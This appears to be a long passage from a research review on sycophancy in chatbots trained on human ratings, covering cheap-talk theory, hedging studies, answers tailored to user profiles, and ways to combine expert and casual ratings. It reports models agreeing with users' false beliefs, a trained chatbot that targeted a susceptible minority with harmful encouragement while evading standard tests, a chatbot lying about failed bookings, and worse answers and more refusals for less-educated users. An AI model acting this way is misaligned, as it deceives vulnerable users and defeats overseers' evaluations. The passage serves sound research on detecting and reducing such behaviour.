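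With more than two possible states, an answer can also be partly vague. Farrell and Gibbons describe a speaker who, in private, would tell one listener which of three states is true and tell the other listener nothing. In public, the speaker reveals whether one particular state is true but doesn't distinguish between the other two. A chatbot might similarly say clearly that a symptom is an emergency, but give the same noncommittal answer whether a milder illness is probably viral or probably bacterial.

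### A laboratory test

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the theory on 48 Princeton students. In each round, a sender saw a coin toss and sent the message "Heads" or "Tails", truthfully or not. Receivers saw the message but not the coin, and chose between two actions. The students played 18 rounds with one receiver, then 20 rounds in which two receivers saw the same message. They changed partners and roles from round to round and earned money according to payoffs that everyone could see.

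Each two-receiver game combined two one-receiver games, so the researchers could measure the effect of adding a second receiver. Where honesty isn't possible, a message should be true about half the time, as if the sender had chosen it at random.

| Case | True messages to each receiver alone | True messages to both | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% and 96% | 100% | 100% |
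| One-sided discipline | 96% and 72% | 92% | 100% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% and 63% | 94% | 100% |
| Subversion | 97% and 72% | 80% | 50% |
| No communication | 72% and 63% | 56% | 50% |

The theory's clearest success was mutual discipline, where senders told the truth about half the time to either receiver alone but 94% of the time to both together. Subversion was weaker than predicted, since the conflicting receiver reduced honesty but didn't eliminate it. In all ten comparisons between a one-receiver game and the matching two-receiver game, senders' truthfulness rose or fell when the theory predicted it would, and stayed about the same when the theory predicted no change.

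Practice may explain part of the change, because the rounds with two receivers always came second. But practice alone wouldn't make senders more honest in some games and less honest in another. The significance tests also treat every decision as independent, although each student made many.

Receivers did less well, matching the predictions in eight of the ten comparisons. They departed furthest from the predictions under one-sided discipline, when their own interests conflicted with the sender's. These receivers should have trusted the message, because the other receiver's presence gave the sender a reason to tell the truth, and 92% of messages were true. Yet they acted on the message only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that they considered only their own conflict with the sender. That can't be the whole explanation, because receivers who had the same conflict but were alone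 with the sender followed the message 56% of the time. When there was a second receiver, most seem to have assumed that the sender was lying and done the opposite.

Receivers in the two-receiver games made fewer mistakes as they gained experience, especially in the most complicated games. But the students struggled to work out how another listener would affect the speaker, even with the payoffs in front of them. Someone rating a chatbot doesn't see who else is rating it or how much their votes count.

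In *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, Li and Peeters studied a harder problem, in which a company has a reason to understate demand to two potential competitors. Companies revealed more than theory predicted, and the competitors noticed. But the competitors' decisions about entering the market were no more efficient than they could have been without any communication.

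### How raters differ from listeners

Farrell and Gibbons's listeners draw rational conclusions and act on them, whereas raters only score answers. A rational listener ignores a speaker who sounds confident about everything, but a reward model that has learned to favour answers that sound confident or agree with the user keeps giving them high scores. Training could therefore produce messages that many users believe, even where the theory predicts that everyone would ignore them.

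For two groups with opposite tastes to keep a model honest, at least one group's rewards also need to depend on the truth. Casual raters who can't tell strong evidence from weak will like confidence equally in both cases, so their gains would be something like (1, −1). If the experts' gains are still (−1, 2), the range of expert shares that allows honesty shrinks to between 33% and 50%. If the experts can't tell either, and their gains are (−1, 1), honesty is possible only when experts make up exactly 50% of the raters.

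In cheap talk, as Wolitzky notes, the listener can't commit in advance to a way of responding, and more outcomes would be possible if they could. A developer, however, makes this kind of commitment by fixing the scoring rule before training the language model. For example, they can decide that a vague answer to a clear question will lose points even if many raters would have let it pass. The thresholds in the table are therefore not strict limits on what training can achieve.

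Vagueness may also be less rewarding in training than in the theory. In the earlier example of pooled votes on three answers about the cold, the hedging answer came last because casual raters nearly always chose something else. A vague answer is rewarded only if each group finds in it what it wanted to hear. Establishing whether models really give such answers requires a way to distinguish them from honest doubt.

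### Warranted uncertainty and evasion

A warranted hedge changes with the evidence, and readers can learn something about the evidence from it. "Infections like this are mostly viral, but I can't examine you, so see a doctor if any of these symptoms appear" is uncertain, but it includes the more likely cause and what would change the advice. "It could be viral or bacterial, and everyone is different" would fit almost any illness. Telling the two kinds of hedge apart may require comparing several answers. If a model hedges as much on questions with clear evidence as on questions without it, the hedging isn't informative.

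*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) concluded that wording alone was not enough to tell warranted qualification from evasion in models' defences of their own reasoning. The researchers searched the defences for cautious words such as "might" and "perhaps", but some of these words have other meanings. "May", for example, can express permission as well as doubt. They also searched for phrases that concede a point, such as "on reflection", but 96.7% of the defences contained none.

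Using another AI model as the judge doesn't remove the problem, because its scores depend on its instructions. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a judge that awards up to four points for hedging, on the grounds that it acknowledges nuance and the limits of one's own view. ELEPHANT, the earlier test of answers to personal questions, counts hedging as a sign of sycophancy. A phrase such as "it depends" could therefore make a model look better on one test and worse on the other.

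Experts can avoid this by deciding case by case what a good answer should contain. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, does this by scoring answers against rubrics, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). Its successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, and physicians developed a separate rubric for each, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). The final score also accounts for length, so a model can't gain points as easily by adding caveats. Neither test needs a general rule about whether hedging is good or bad, because the rubrics can reward doubt in one case and a firm instruction in another.

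*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a study of training on rubric scores, gives an example from a category called "hedging under uncertainty". A user asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea as a treatment for mild depression. An answer loses 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as other antidepressants. It gains 8 for explaining that saffron may support mood but isn't enough as a treatment on its own, and 7 for discussing the clinical trials while acknowledging that their results are uncertain.

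The original model overclaimed and lost the 10 points. After training, the model avoided that claim and met both positive criteria. An answer that said only that results vary and the user should ask a doctor would also have avoided the penalty, but would probably have earned neither the 8 points nor the 7. This rubric therefore ranks an uncertain but informative answer above an evasive one, and an evasive answer above a false claim. Raters who followed it would not reward caution alone, so they would resemble the experts with gains of (2, 2) more than those with gains of (−1, 2). The researchers chose this case to illustrate their method's success, so it doesn't show how reliably such training works.

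### How often do models avoid committing themselves?

Models seem to be much less direct than people when giving personal advice. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people who had answered the same open-ended questions about relationships, work and other personal matters. It classed answers as indirect if they hedged or offered vague suggestions instead of clear statements. The models' answers were indirect 84% of the time, compared with 21% for the people's.

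Much of this gap may be politeness. In an example from the study's first version, released a year earlier (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), someone with depression and social anxiety asks how to be more positive. A person tells them to start writing lists of things they are grateful for. GPT-4o offers "strategies that might help", which the study counts as indirect. The phrase is softer than an order, but it isn't evasive.

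*FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, makes the related criticism that ELEPHANT's scores for single replies record whether a feature is present, not whether it is appropriate. The researchers wrote deliberately cold replies that scored well on ELEPHANT, but most of these replies failed the new test's check for a suitable level of validation. A developer who only minimized indirectness could end up with a model that is curt or gives firm advice on weak evidence.

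In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) applied the same measure to newer models in April and May 2026. They used 1,000 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, so plain criticism was arguably called for. They put each post to four models through both the developer interface and the consumer chatbot.

| Model | Indirect answers, developer interface | Indirect answers, consumer chatbot |
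|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 75% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 46% |

All four were more indirect in the consumer chatbot, and Claude's rate nearly doubled. Klem and Peters suggest that this may be because companies add instructions to be warm and supportive, though they couldn't test it. If they are right, a company can make a model much less direct without collecting any new ratings, so it is risky to infer anything about the raters from how much a finished chatbot hedges.

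The percentages are probably too high. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and two people checked a sample of 100. The two people agreed with each other on 74, which is weak agreement (a kappa of 0.36). Among those 74, they labelled 20% of answers indirect, while GPT-4o labelled 39% indirect. The comparison between interfaces is more trustworthy than the percentages because GPT-4o labelled both sets.

On factual questions, models have the opposite problem. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged only 25% of their wrong answers. They hedged 11% of their right ones, so the hedges carried some information. A hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time and an unhedged one 40% of the time. But hedging scored only 0.56 as a way of telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

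Some questions left out information needed for a good answer. When models answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, yet only 27 of 471 such answers (about 6%) included a stated assumption or a note that something was missing. A short, warranted hedge would have been especially useful in these cases.

Together, these studies suggest that models often soften advice that might offend someone but state doubtful facts without hedging. This is roughly what one would expect if models hedged based more on the risk of displeasing the user than on the strength of the evidence. But the studies tested different models and defined hedging differently, so the contrast is only suggestive.

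Some evidence suggests that preference data favor indirect answers. In the 2025 version of their paper, Cheng, Yu and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets, two-thirds of them from PRISM. The preferred answers were significantly more indirect than the rejected ones, and also more validating. Raters might have liked the indirectness itself or something that tends to come with it, such as a warmer tone. The researchers did not compare experts with casual raters.

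None of these studies varied the mix of raters and then measured how much the trained model hedged, so the link between the two is a prediction from Farrell and Gibbons's theory, with numbers that nobody has estimated. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same questions with different shares of expert raters, then counting hedges separately on questions where the evidence is clear and where it is weak. If experts reward caution regardless of the evidence, a very high expert share should produce needless hedging on the clear questions. If they reward caution only when it is warranted, as the saffron rubric does, a higher expert share should add hedges only where the evidence is weak.

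## Can a model learn to give each group a different answer?

Unlike Farrell and Gibbons's public speaker, who has to send both listeners the same message, a chatbot can vary its answer because its input often includes cues about who is asking. Users mention their jobs, write in technical or everyday language, and leave details in a stored profile that the chatbot uses in later conversations. If people who give different cues also rate answers differently, training can teach the model one answer for specialists and another for everyone else.

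In the invented voting rates for green mucus, experts choose the agreeing answer 10% of the time and casual raters choose it 65% of the time. Suppose that experts make up 30% of the raters, that everyone rates answers to their own questions, and that the model can tell the groups apart. A model that corrects everyone gets 51.5% of the votes, while one that corrects the experts and agrees with the casual raters gets 72.5%, with a majority in both groups. The second model gets more votes by confirming the mistake for the casual raters, who are the least able to notice it.

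Hiring more experts wouldn't fix this, because their votes would affect only the answers given to experts. With the starting model and optimization strength used earlier, training would raise agreement with casual users from 30% to 90% whatever the overall share of experts.

### Private and public messages

In *How to talk to multiple audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2011) work out when a speaker does better by talking to two listeners separately. The truth in their model is a number between 0 and 1 that only the speaker knows, such as how urgently a symptom needs attention. Each listener chooses a response on the same scale. The speaker wants both responses to match the truth, while a listener with bias $b$ wants to respond at the truth plus $b$. Losses grow with the square of the gap between the actual and desired responses.

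A speaker who sends private messages treats each listener as if the other didn't exist, while a speaker who sends a public message acts as if there were a single listener whose bias is the average of the two. The bias that matters is therefore each listener's own in private and the average in public. If every value of the truth is equally likely, the speaker can convey some information only when that bias is smaller than 1/4 in either direction, and can convey all of it when the bias is zero.

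| Listeners' biases | Speaker's average loss, private messages | Speaker's average loss, public message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1/2 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| −1/2 and 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 0 and 1/4 | 0.146 | 0.135 |

In the first row, the speaker can tell the unbiased listener everything in private and the biased one nothing. In public, the average bias of 1/4 is too large, so neither learns anything. In the second row, both listeners are too biased to believe a private message, but their biases cancel in public. An honest announcement leaves one response half a point too low and the other half a point too high, for a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Exaggerating by 0.1 would raise the loss to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, so the speaker has no reason to lie.

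In general, private messages are at least as good for the speaker as a public one when the listeners' average bias is large. When the average is small, a public message is better if the listeners' biases are far apart, and either can be better if they are fairly similar.

Combining public and private messages can convey more than either alone. With biases of 0 and 1/4, the speaker can announce publicly whether the truth is above or below about 0.73, which prevents the speaker from telling one listener "high" and the other "low". If the truth is above the threshold, the speaker can then privately tell the unbiased listener the exact value. This lowers the loss to 0.129.

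The speaker gives the unbiased listener no further detail when the truth is below 0.73, even though their interests are identical. If that listener always learned the exact value, the announcement would affect only the biased listener, and the speaker would no longer have a reason to make it honestly.

Goltsman and Pavlov also cover a speaker who cares more about one listener than the other, and the weight on each listener can be compared to the expert share. If experts have no bias and casual raters have a bias of 1/2, a public answer can be informative only when experts carry more than half the weight. With private answers, casual raters learn nothing useful at any expert share. But real users may believe a private answer that flatters them, and separate answers would then do more harm than the theory implies.

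### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training can teach a chatbot to give different groups different answers. They used another language model to play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10. They counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and trained the chatbot on both sets. Then they collected new conversations and repeated the process. Their main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training.

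In one setting, simulated users told a therapy-style chatbot about a harmful habit or temptation. Most rewarded sound advice, but a susceptible minority rewarded encouragement to give in. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, and the susceptible users' profiles suggested that they were easily persuaded or too dependent on the chatbot.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful choices in that group while behaving appropriately with the others. It also did so when the profiles distinguished the two groups by details other than gullibility.

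If 2% of users were susceptible, a chatbot that misbehaved with all of them and no one else would do so in only 2 conversations out of 100, so an average over all users would barely change. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed the misbehavior, because the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on these tests as it had before training.

Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In another, a chatbot that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking.

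The experiment shows that training can lead a model to give different groups different answers, but not how often this happens. The simulated users differed more clearly than real people would, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can't adapt to that person. The risk is greater when a model is trained on thumbs-up clicks, as in the GPT-4o update, because the person asking the question also rates the answer.

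### Do models respond to claims of expertise?

A model can't treat specialists differently unless it responds to signs of expertise. *When Truth Is Overridden*, published in August 2025, found almost no such response in seven models. The models answered multiple-choice questions in which the user claimed to believe a wrong answer, and they chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced expert changed the rate by no more than 4.4% for any model. The models' internal activity was also largely the same for all three descriptions.

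This is good evidence against one simple kind of favouritism, but it has limits. The models had only about 7 to 8 billion parameters. At least two of them, OPT and Pythia, had no training on human preferences, so they could not have learned what different raters like. The models also replied with a single letter, so they could not vary an explanation.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) got a very different result in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* with three models of similar size, including Llama-3.1-8B, one of the seven. They added a hint to medical exam questions saying that a person of a certain rank believed a wrong answer was correct. Accuracy was roughly 60% without a hint. It dropped to between 15% and 34% when the hint came from a board-certified physician, while the same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

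The set-up probably explains much of the difference. Joswin and colleagues attributed the wrong answer to a third person, not the user, and placed it after the question. They also used medical ranks on medical questions, where rank is relevant. Small models can evidently respond to expertise, but it is still unclear how much they respond when users claim it themselves.

A physician's opinion is better evidence than a layperson's, so a model that gives it more weight isn't necessarily pandering. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic adopted a wrong answer more often when its source seemed more reliable. They then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference to how often the models followed the user's mistake, which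 suggests that the models weren't adjusting their answers to please the reader. But in both conditions they also told the models that only correctness would count, which may have removed a reason to please the user.

### Apparent education and stored memories

Users can also get worse answers even when they haven't stated an opinion for the model to agree with. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all significantly less accurate for users with less education than with no biography. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated, non-native English speakers, compared with 3.6% with no biography.

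Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters with less expertise may have rewarded answers that confirmed their beliefs, and that models then learned to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. They didn't test this explanation, and the training text may contain the same prejudice. The models they tested are also at least two generations out of date, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the biographies were caricatures.

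Stored memories let a chatbot use such details without the user repeating them. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) built memory profiles from two weeks of real conversations from 38 US college students, then asked five models for advice on other people's personal disputes. With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed too readily 45% more often, Claude Sonnet 4 33% more often and GPT 4.1 Mini 16% more often. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly.

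In a larger test with invented users, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message, not just to the presence of a profile.

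How a chatbot stores memories also affects sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports more sycophancy from systems that extract memories than from models that reread the old conversations, and finds that the extraction step adds much of it. Even without memories, about 30% of answers counted as sycophantic in a *PersistBench* (2026) test of five models, although the AI judge could see the memories withheld from the models and may have marked some answers unfairly.

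Personalization can also make a model more independent. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalization always made models more emotionally supportive. But models that knew more about the user were less likely to accept the user's framing when giving open-ended personal advice, though they were more likely to give way in a debate. A good adviser might also question someone's framing more after learning about their circumstances, which can provide grounds for disagreement.

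None of these studies varied who rated the models during training. They show that models give different people different answers, but the cause could be the raters, the pre-training text or the instructions that come with a stored profile.

### Tailoring an answer without changing its claims

A physician and a patient can reasonably get different answers about green mucus. The physician might read that purulent discharge doesn't distinguish bacterial from viral infection, with figures from a guideline. The patient might read that green mucus is common with ordinary colds and doesn't mean antibiotics will help. These answers differ in wording and depth but don't contradict each other. An answer that presented antibiotics to the patient as a sensible next step would contradict the physician's.

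Useful tailoring resembles Goltsman and Pavlov's combined messages in that everyone gets the same central claim, and some people get extra detail consistent with it. Confidence is part of the claim, so telling one reader that an infection is "probably viral" and another that it "could be either" would be inconsistent if the evidence were the same. But some facts about the user should change the claims. For example, a drug that suits most adults may be wrong for someone who is pregnant.

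Omissions are harder to classify. A specialist may not need the basics, but leaving out a fact that would change someone's decision can mislead them as much as a false statement. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) propose a "factual floor", a set of core facts that every user should receive when relevant, while tone, vocabulary and detail can vary.

### A test with paired descriptions

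The most direct way to find inconsistent claims is to ask the same question with different descriptions of the user and compare the answers. *Who's Asking?* (2025) did this for factual questions and found that a self-description could change whether the answer was correct. Yousefi and colleagues used the same method for advice on quitting smoking. They wrote 12 self-descriptions, one for each combination of four ages and three levels of expertise, and asked six models four questions with each description. They repeated every combination five times, then used software to count how many of seven kinds of fact, such as nicotine replacement or withdrawal symptoms, each answer mentioned.

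Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer facts than they gave novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, averaging 2.7 facts for experts and 4.2 for novices. One of its answers to a 40-year-old lung specialist who smoked focused on professional shame and included only two of the seven facts. GPT-5.5 gave experts slightly more facts than novices. But all six models were more likely to refer novices to a doctor or another authority, so neither group got the better answer in every respect.

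The models also named prescription medicines much less often to 16-year-olds than to adults. This difference may be partly correct, because the official US guidance for adults doesn't extend to teenagers. The software counted a medicine as mentioned whether the answer recommended it or warned against it, so the counts aren't enough to determine whether the difference is correct.

Adding an instruction to respect the factual floor narrowed the gap between experts and novices in three of the five models that showed a gap. It also raised the number of facts in most models' answers, but Grok 4.3's answers became so much shorter that they contained fewer facts. The expert descriptions differed from the others in occupation and smoking history as well as knowledge, so Yousefi and colleagues don't attribute the gap to expertise alone.

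A stricter version of the test would change one detail of the description at a time, on questions where that detail shouldn't affect the answer. Reviewers who couldn't see the descriptions would list each answer's claims and mark whether the other answers asserted, denied or omitted them, and with how much confidence. The test would also need several answers to each description, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose two answers to the same description conflict on 10% of claims. The description probably matters little if answers to different descriptions conflict on 12%, and probably matters a lot if they conflict on 30%.

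Comparing only the final recommendations could miss a change in the reasoning behind them. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models open-ended questions along with irrelevant facts about the user, such as education or occupation. The final answers often remained plausible, but the reasoning shifted noticeably towards different values, for example from ethical responsibility to emotional connection. Meaningless changes to the prompt, such as extra punctuation, had no significant effect in the two models used to check the method.

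The user in each pair should state the same mistaken belief, so that the comparison also tests for sycophancy. Some pairs should convey expertise through writing style or a stored profile, since few people introduce themselves to a chatbot. Outsiders could still miss a cue that matters for only 2% of users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The developer is more likely to find such a cue because it can draw the descriptions from the conversations that users rated. It could also train a second copy of the model with those cues removed. If the original's claims to specialists conflicted with its claims to other users more often than the copy's did, the ratings would be a likely cause.

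## How can expert and casual ratings be combined?

How much weight experts should get depends partly on what a rating is for. Coyne distinguishes three purposes. First, raters may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. Second, they may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Third, they may have authority, meaning their verdict gives the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, much as a legislature's vote counts even when an official thinks it is mistaken.

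The table applies each purpose to three questions that might come up in training a chatbot.

| Purpose of the rating | Does green mucus call for antibiotics? | Should the answer sound chatty or formal? | Should vaccination be compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Most weight to whoever best predicts the designers' verdict, probably physicians if the designers want the correct answer | Most weight to raters who know the company's style | Most weight to raters who share the designers' view |
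| Evidence | Most weight to physicians | Most weight to users, who know what they like | A representative sample shows what people think, but not who is right |
| Authority | Equal votes for a representative sample, so physicians count for little | Equal votes for a representative sample | Equal votes for a representative sample |

Coyne recommends using ratings for a different purpose with each kind of question. Ratings of a drug dose should serve as evidence. Tone has no correct answer and the company owns the product, so raters can extend the designers' judgement, perhaps with users' ratings as evidence of what customers like. On political controversies, raters should have authority. This can hold even for questions with a factual answer, such as who won the 2020 US election, where Coyne would let the public decide whether a chatbot should take a stance.

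Authority in this sense requires a random or representative group of raters and a company that agrees to follow their decision. Thumbs-up clicks may be useful evidence of what some users liked, but they don't amount to a public vote because the users who click are self-selected.

### Weighting and filtering raters

One way to combine ratings is to estimate how reliable each rater is and give reliable raters more weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this using only the votes and a label identifying each rater, not the raters' qualifications. The method estimates which answer in each pair is better, relying more on raters who seem reliable. It then re-estimates each rater's reliability from how often they chose those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Training then gives more weight to pairs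 on which reliable raters agree. A pair with unanimous votes gets a weight of 0.88, and an evenly split pair gets 0.50.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, the dataset with two experts and two crowdworkers per pair. It raised a small Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general quality, from 43.7% with ordinary DPO to 46.6%. A small Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of the other comparisons showed gains, but the benchmarks didn't measure sycophancy. The method also needs several votes on each pair and many votes from each rater. Most of the raters with the lowest reliability scores had rated too few answers for a stable estimate.

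The greater danger is a mistake that most raters share. In the invented votes about green mucus, the agreeing answer gets 59.5% of the votes when experts cast 10% of them. If most questions were like this one, the method would probably treat the agreeing answer as better. Casual raters would then appear to be right 65% of the time and physicians 10%. Because Huang and colleagues' method also learns the direction of each rater's errors, it could even count a physician's vote for the correction as evidence against the correction.

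Other versions have related limits. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own weight, but can identify the true preferences only if most comparisons are reliable. *REALM* (2026) estimates each rater's expertise without any known answers. It ranked raters correctly in every test, but when a task had only two options, as preference votes often do, it estimated a reliable rater's expertise at 0.28 instead of 0.9. A developer can guard against these failures by including some questions with known answers, especially questions about common misconceptions, and measuring reliability on those.

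These methods don't suit contested values. If raters disagree about compulsory vaccination, a method that estimates one true preference will treat the minority as unreliable.

Filtering removes unreliable raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who contradicted themselves. In one of their datasets, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request to an AI model is on a scale from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a request harmful in 18.6% of cases.

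Filtering raters by consistency can change the ratings as well as reduce noise. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. Part of the difference could come from the scale, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

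Filtering out inconsistent raters is fairly cheap, but it requires asking raters some questions more than once. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't use them to screen people in advance. Filtering also doesn't catch consistent mistakes. Someone who always believes that green mucus calls for antibiotics would pass the test.

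### Sending questions to different raters

A developer can also send each question to the raters best able to judge it. Coyne recommends collecting ratings of different qualities separately, because who should rate, what instructions they need and how their votes should be counted all depend on the purpose. No published study appears to have compared this arrangement with a single pool of experts and users.

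*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to pick 7,034 medical questions out of 103,575 in public preference datasets, then had three physicians vote on each pair of answers. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Physicians agreed with the original votes, which came mostly from ordinary users, 60% to 64% of the time. Sending the questions to physicians therefore changed many votes, but physicians disagreed with one another almost as often as with the original votes.

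Sorting by question fails when one answer involves several kinds of judgement. A reply to a frightened parent about antibiotics, for example, has to be both correct and kind. Physicians could rate its accuracy and parents its tone, but the developer would then have to decide how much each score should count, which Coyne leaves open.

### Accuracy floors and the agreement penalty

An accuracy floor avoids having to fix the relative weights in advance. The developer trains one reward model on users' approval and another on experts' judgements of accuracy, then looks for the model that achieves

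$$\max\ \mathrm{E}[r_{\text{approval}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{E}[r_{\text{accuracy}}] \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable average accuracy score. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model still applies. In practice, the algorithm adds the two scores together after multiplying accuracy by a number $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ whenever the model falls below the floor and lowers it when there is room to spare.

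In the cold example, suppose the floor allows the model to agree with the user's mistake at most 10% of the time. With the starting model and optimization strength used earlier (30% agreement and $\beta = 5$), $\lambda$ settles at about 0.40. If casual raters chose the agreeing answer 80% of the time instead of 65%, $\lambda$ would rise to 0.75 and agreement would stay at 10%. If $\lambda$ were instead fixed at 0.40, agreement would rise to 84%.

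The technique comes from Safe RLHF, which maximizes helpfulness while keeping a separate harm score below a limit, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) comes closer to an accuracy floor, because it sets a minimum for one of two learned rewards. In its simulation, the model's helpfulness score had to rise 70% of the way from the starting model's score to that of a model that always chose the highest-scoring answer. The results are scores from learned reward models, so they don't show whether people would find the answers more helpful. Such a floor might have limited the loss of helpfulness in Meta's experiment with love reactions.

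The floor adds the expense of a second set of ratings and a second reward model. With enough training, the language model can learn to exploit errors in the accuracy model, as with any reward model. Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet the floor, although *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) proposes a version with a probabilistic guarantee. The floor also applies only to average accuracy, so a model that was always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the other 10% would satisfy a 90% floor. Setting separate floors for different subjects would help.

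Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower constraint: training should not make the model agree with false beliefs more often than it did before. They subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses the user's false belief. For a prompt $x$, the smallest penalty that works is

$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average over its correcting answers. If training would already reduce agreement, $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$ and the penalty is zero.

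With two answers and an expert share of 10%, the penalty is 0.38. This exactly cancels the agreeing answer's lead, so agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 75%. In the earlier example, where some agreeing answers recommended leftover antibiotics, the penalty is 0.60, even though agreeing answers had the lower average score.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty is the least disruptive correction. It produces the model closest to the result of ordinary RLHF among all models that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model. The penalty doesn't change how agreeing answers rank against each other, or how answers that correct the belief rank against each other.

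However, Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty and describe this part of their work as theoretical. They cite an earlier study by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing the best of several answers.

The penalty only stops agreement from increasing, so a model that agreed with a false belief 90% of the time before training could still do so afterwards. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is also impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that holds average agreement steady. Suppose a model initially agrees 30% of the time on each of two equally common questions. Raters favour agreement by 0.62 on one and are evenly divided on the other. A penalty of 0.41 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 55% on the first question and falls to 5% on the second.

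A developer would also need to know which user beliefs are false and detect when an answer endorses them. A model trained against an imperfect detector could learn to endorse false beliefs by implication or by leaving out contrary facts.

### Rubrics written by experts

Lyu and colleagues also tested rubrics. They had GPT-5.1 draft one for each of their 7,034 medical questions. One physician reviewed each draft, a second checked the changes, and they repeated this until both approved. The researchers then trained a small Qwen model, using another AI model to apply the rubrics. They also condensed the physicians' revisions into 119 general principles, which GPT-5.1 used to write rubrics for new questions.

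| Training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Safety and ethics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| AI-drafted rubrics | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Physician-revised rubrics | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

Most of the improvement on the hard questions came from using rubrics at all. The physicians' revisions added 1.7 points on those questions and 4.1 overall, but the safety score fell by 3.6. The principles did about as well as the individually revised rubrics on the same questions and could be applied to many more questions. This suggests experts may contribute more by writing reusable principles than by editing one rubric at a time. Experts can also help by supplying correct answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that AI-written rubrics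 worked better when the model writing them had a reference answer.

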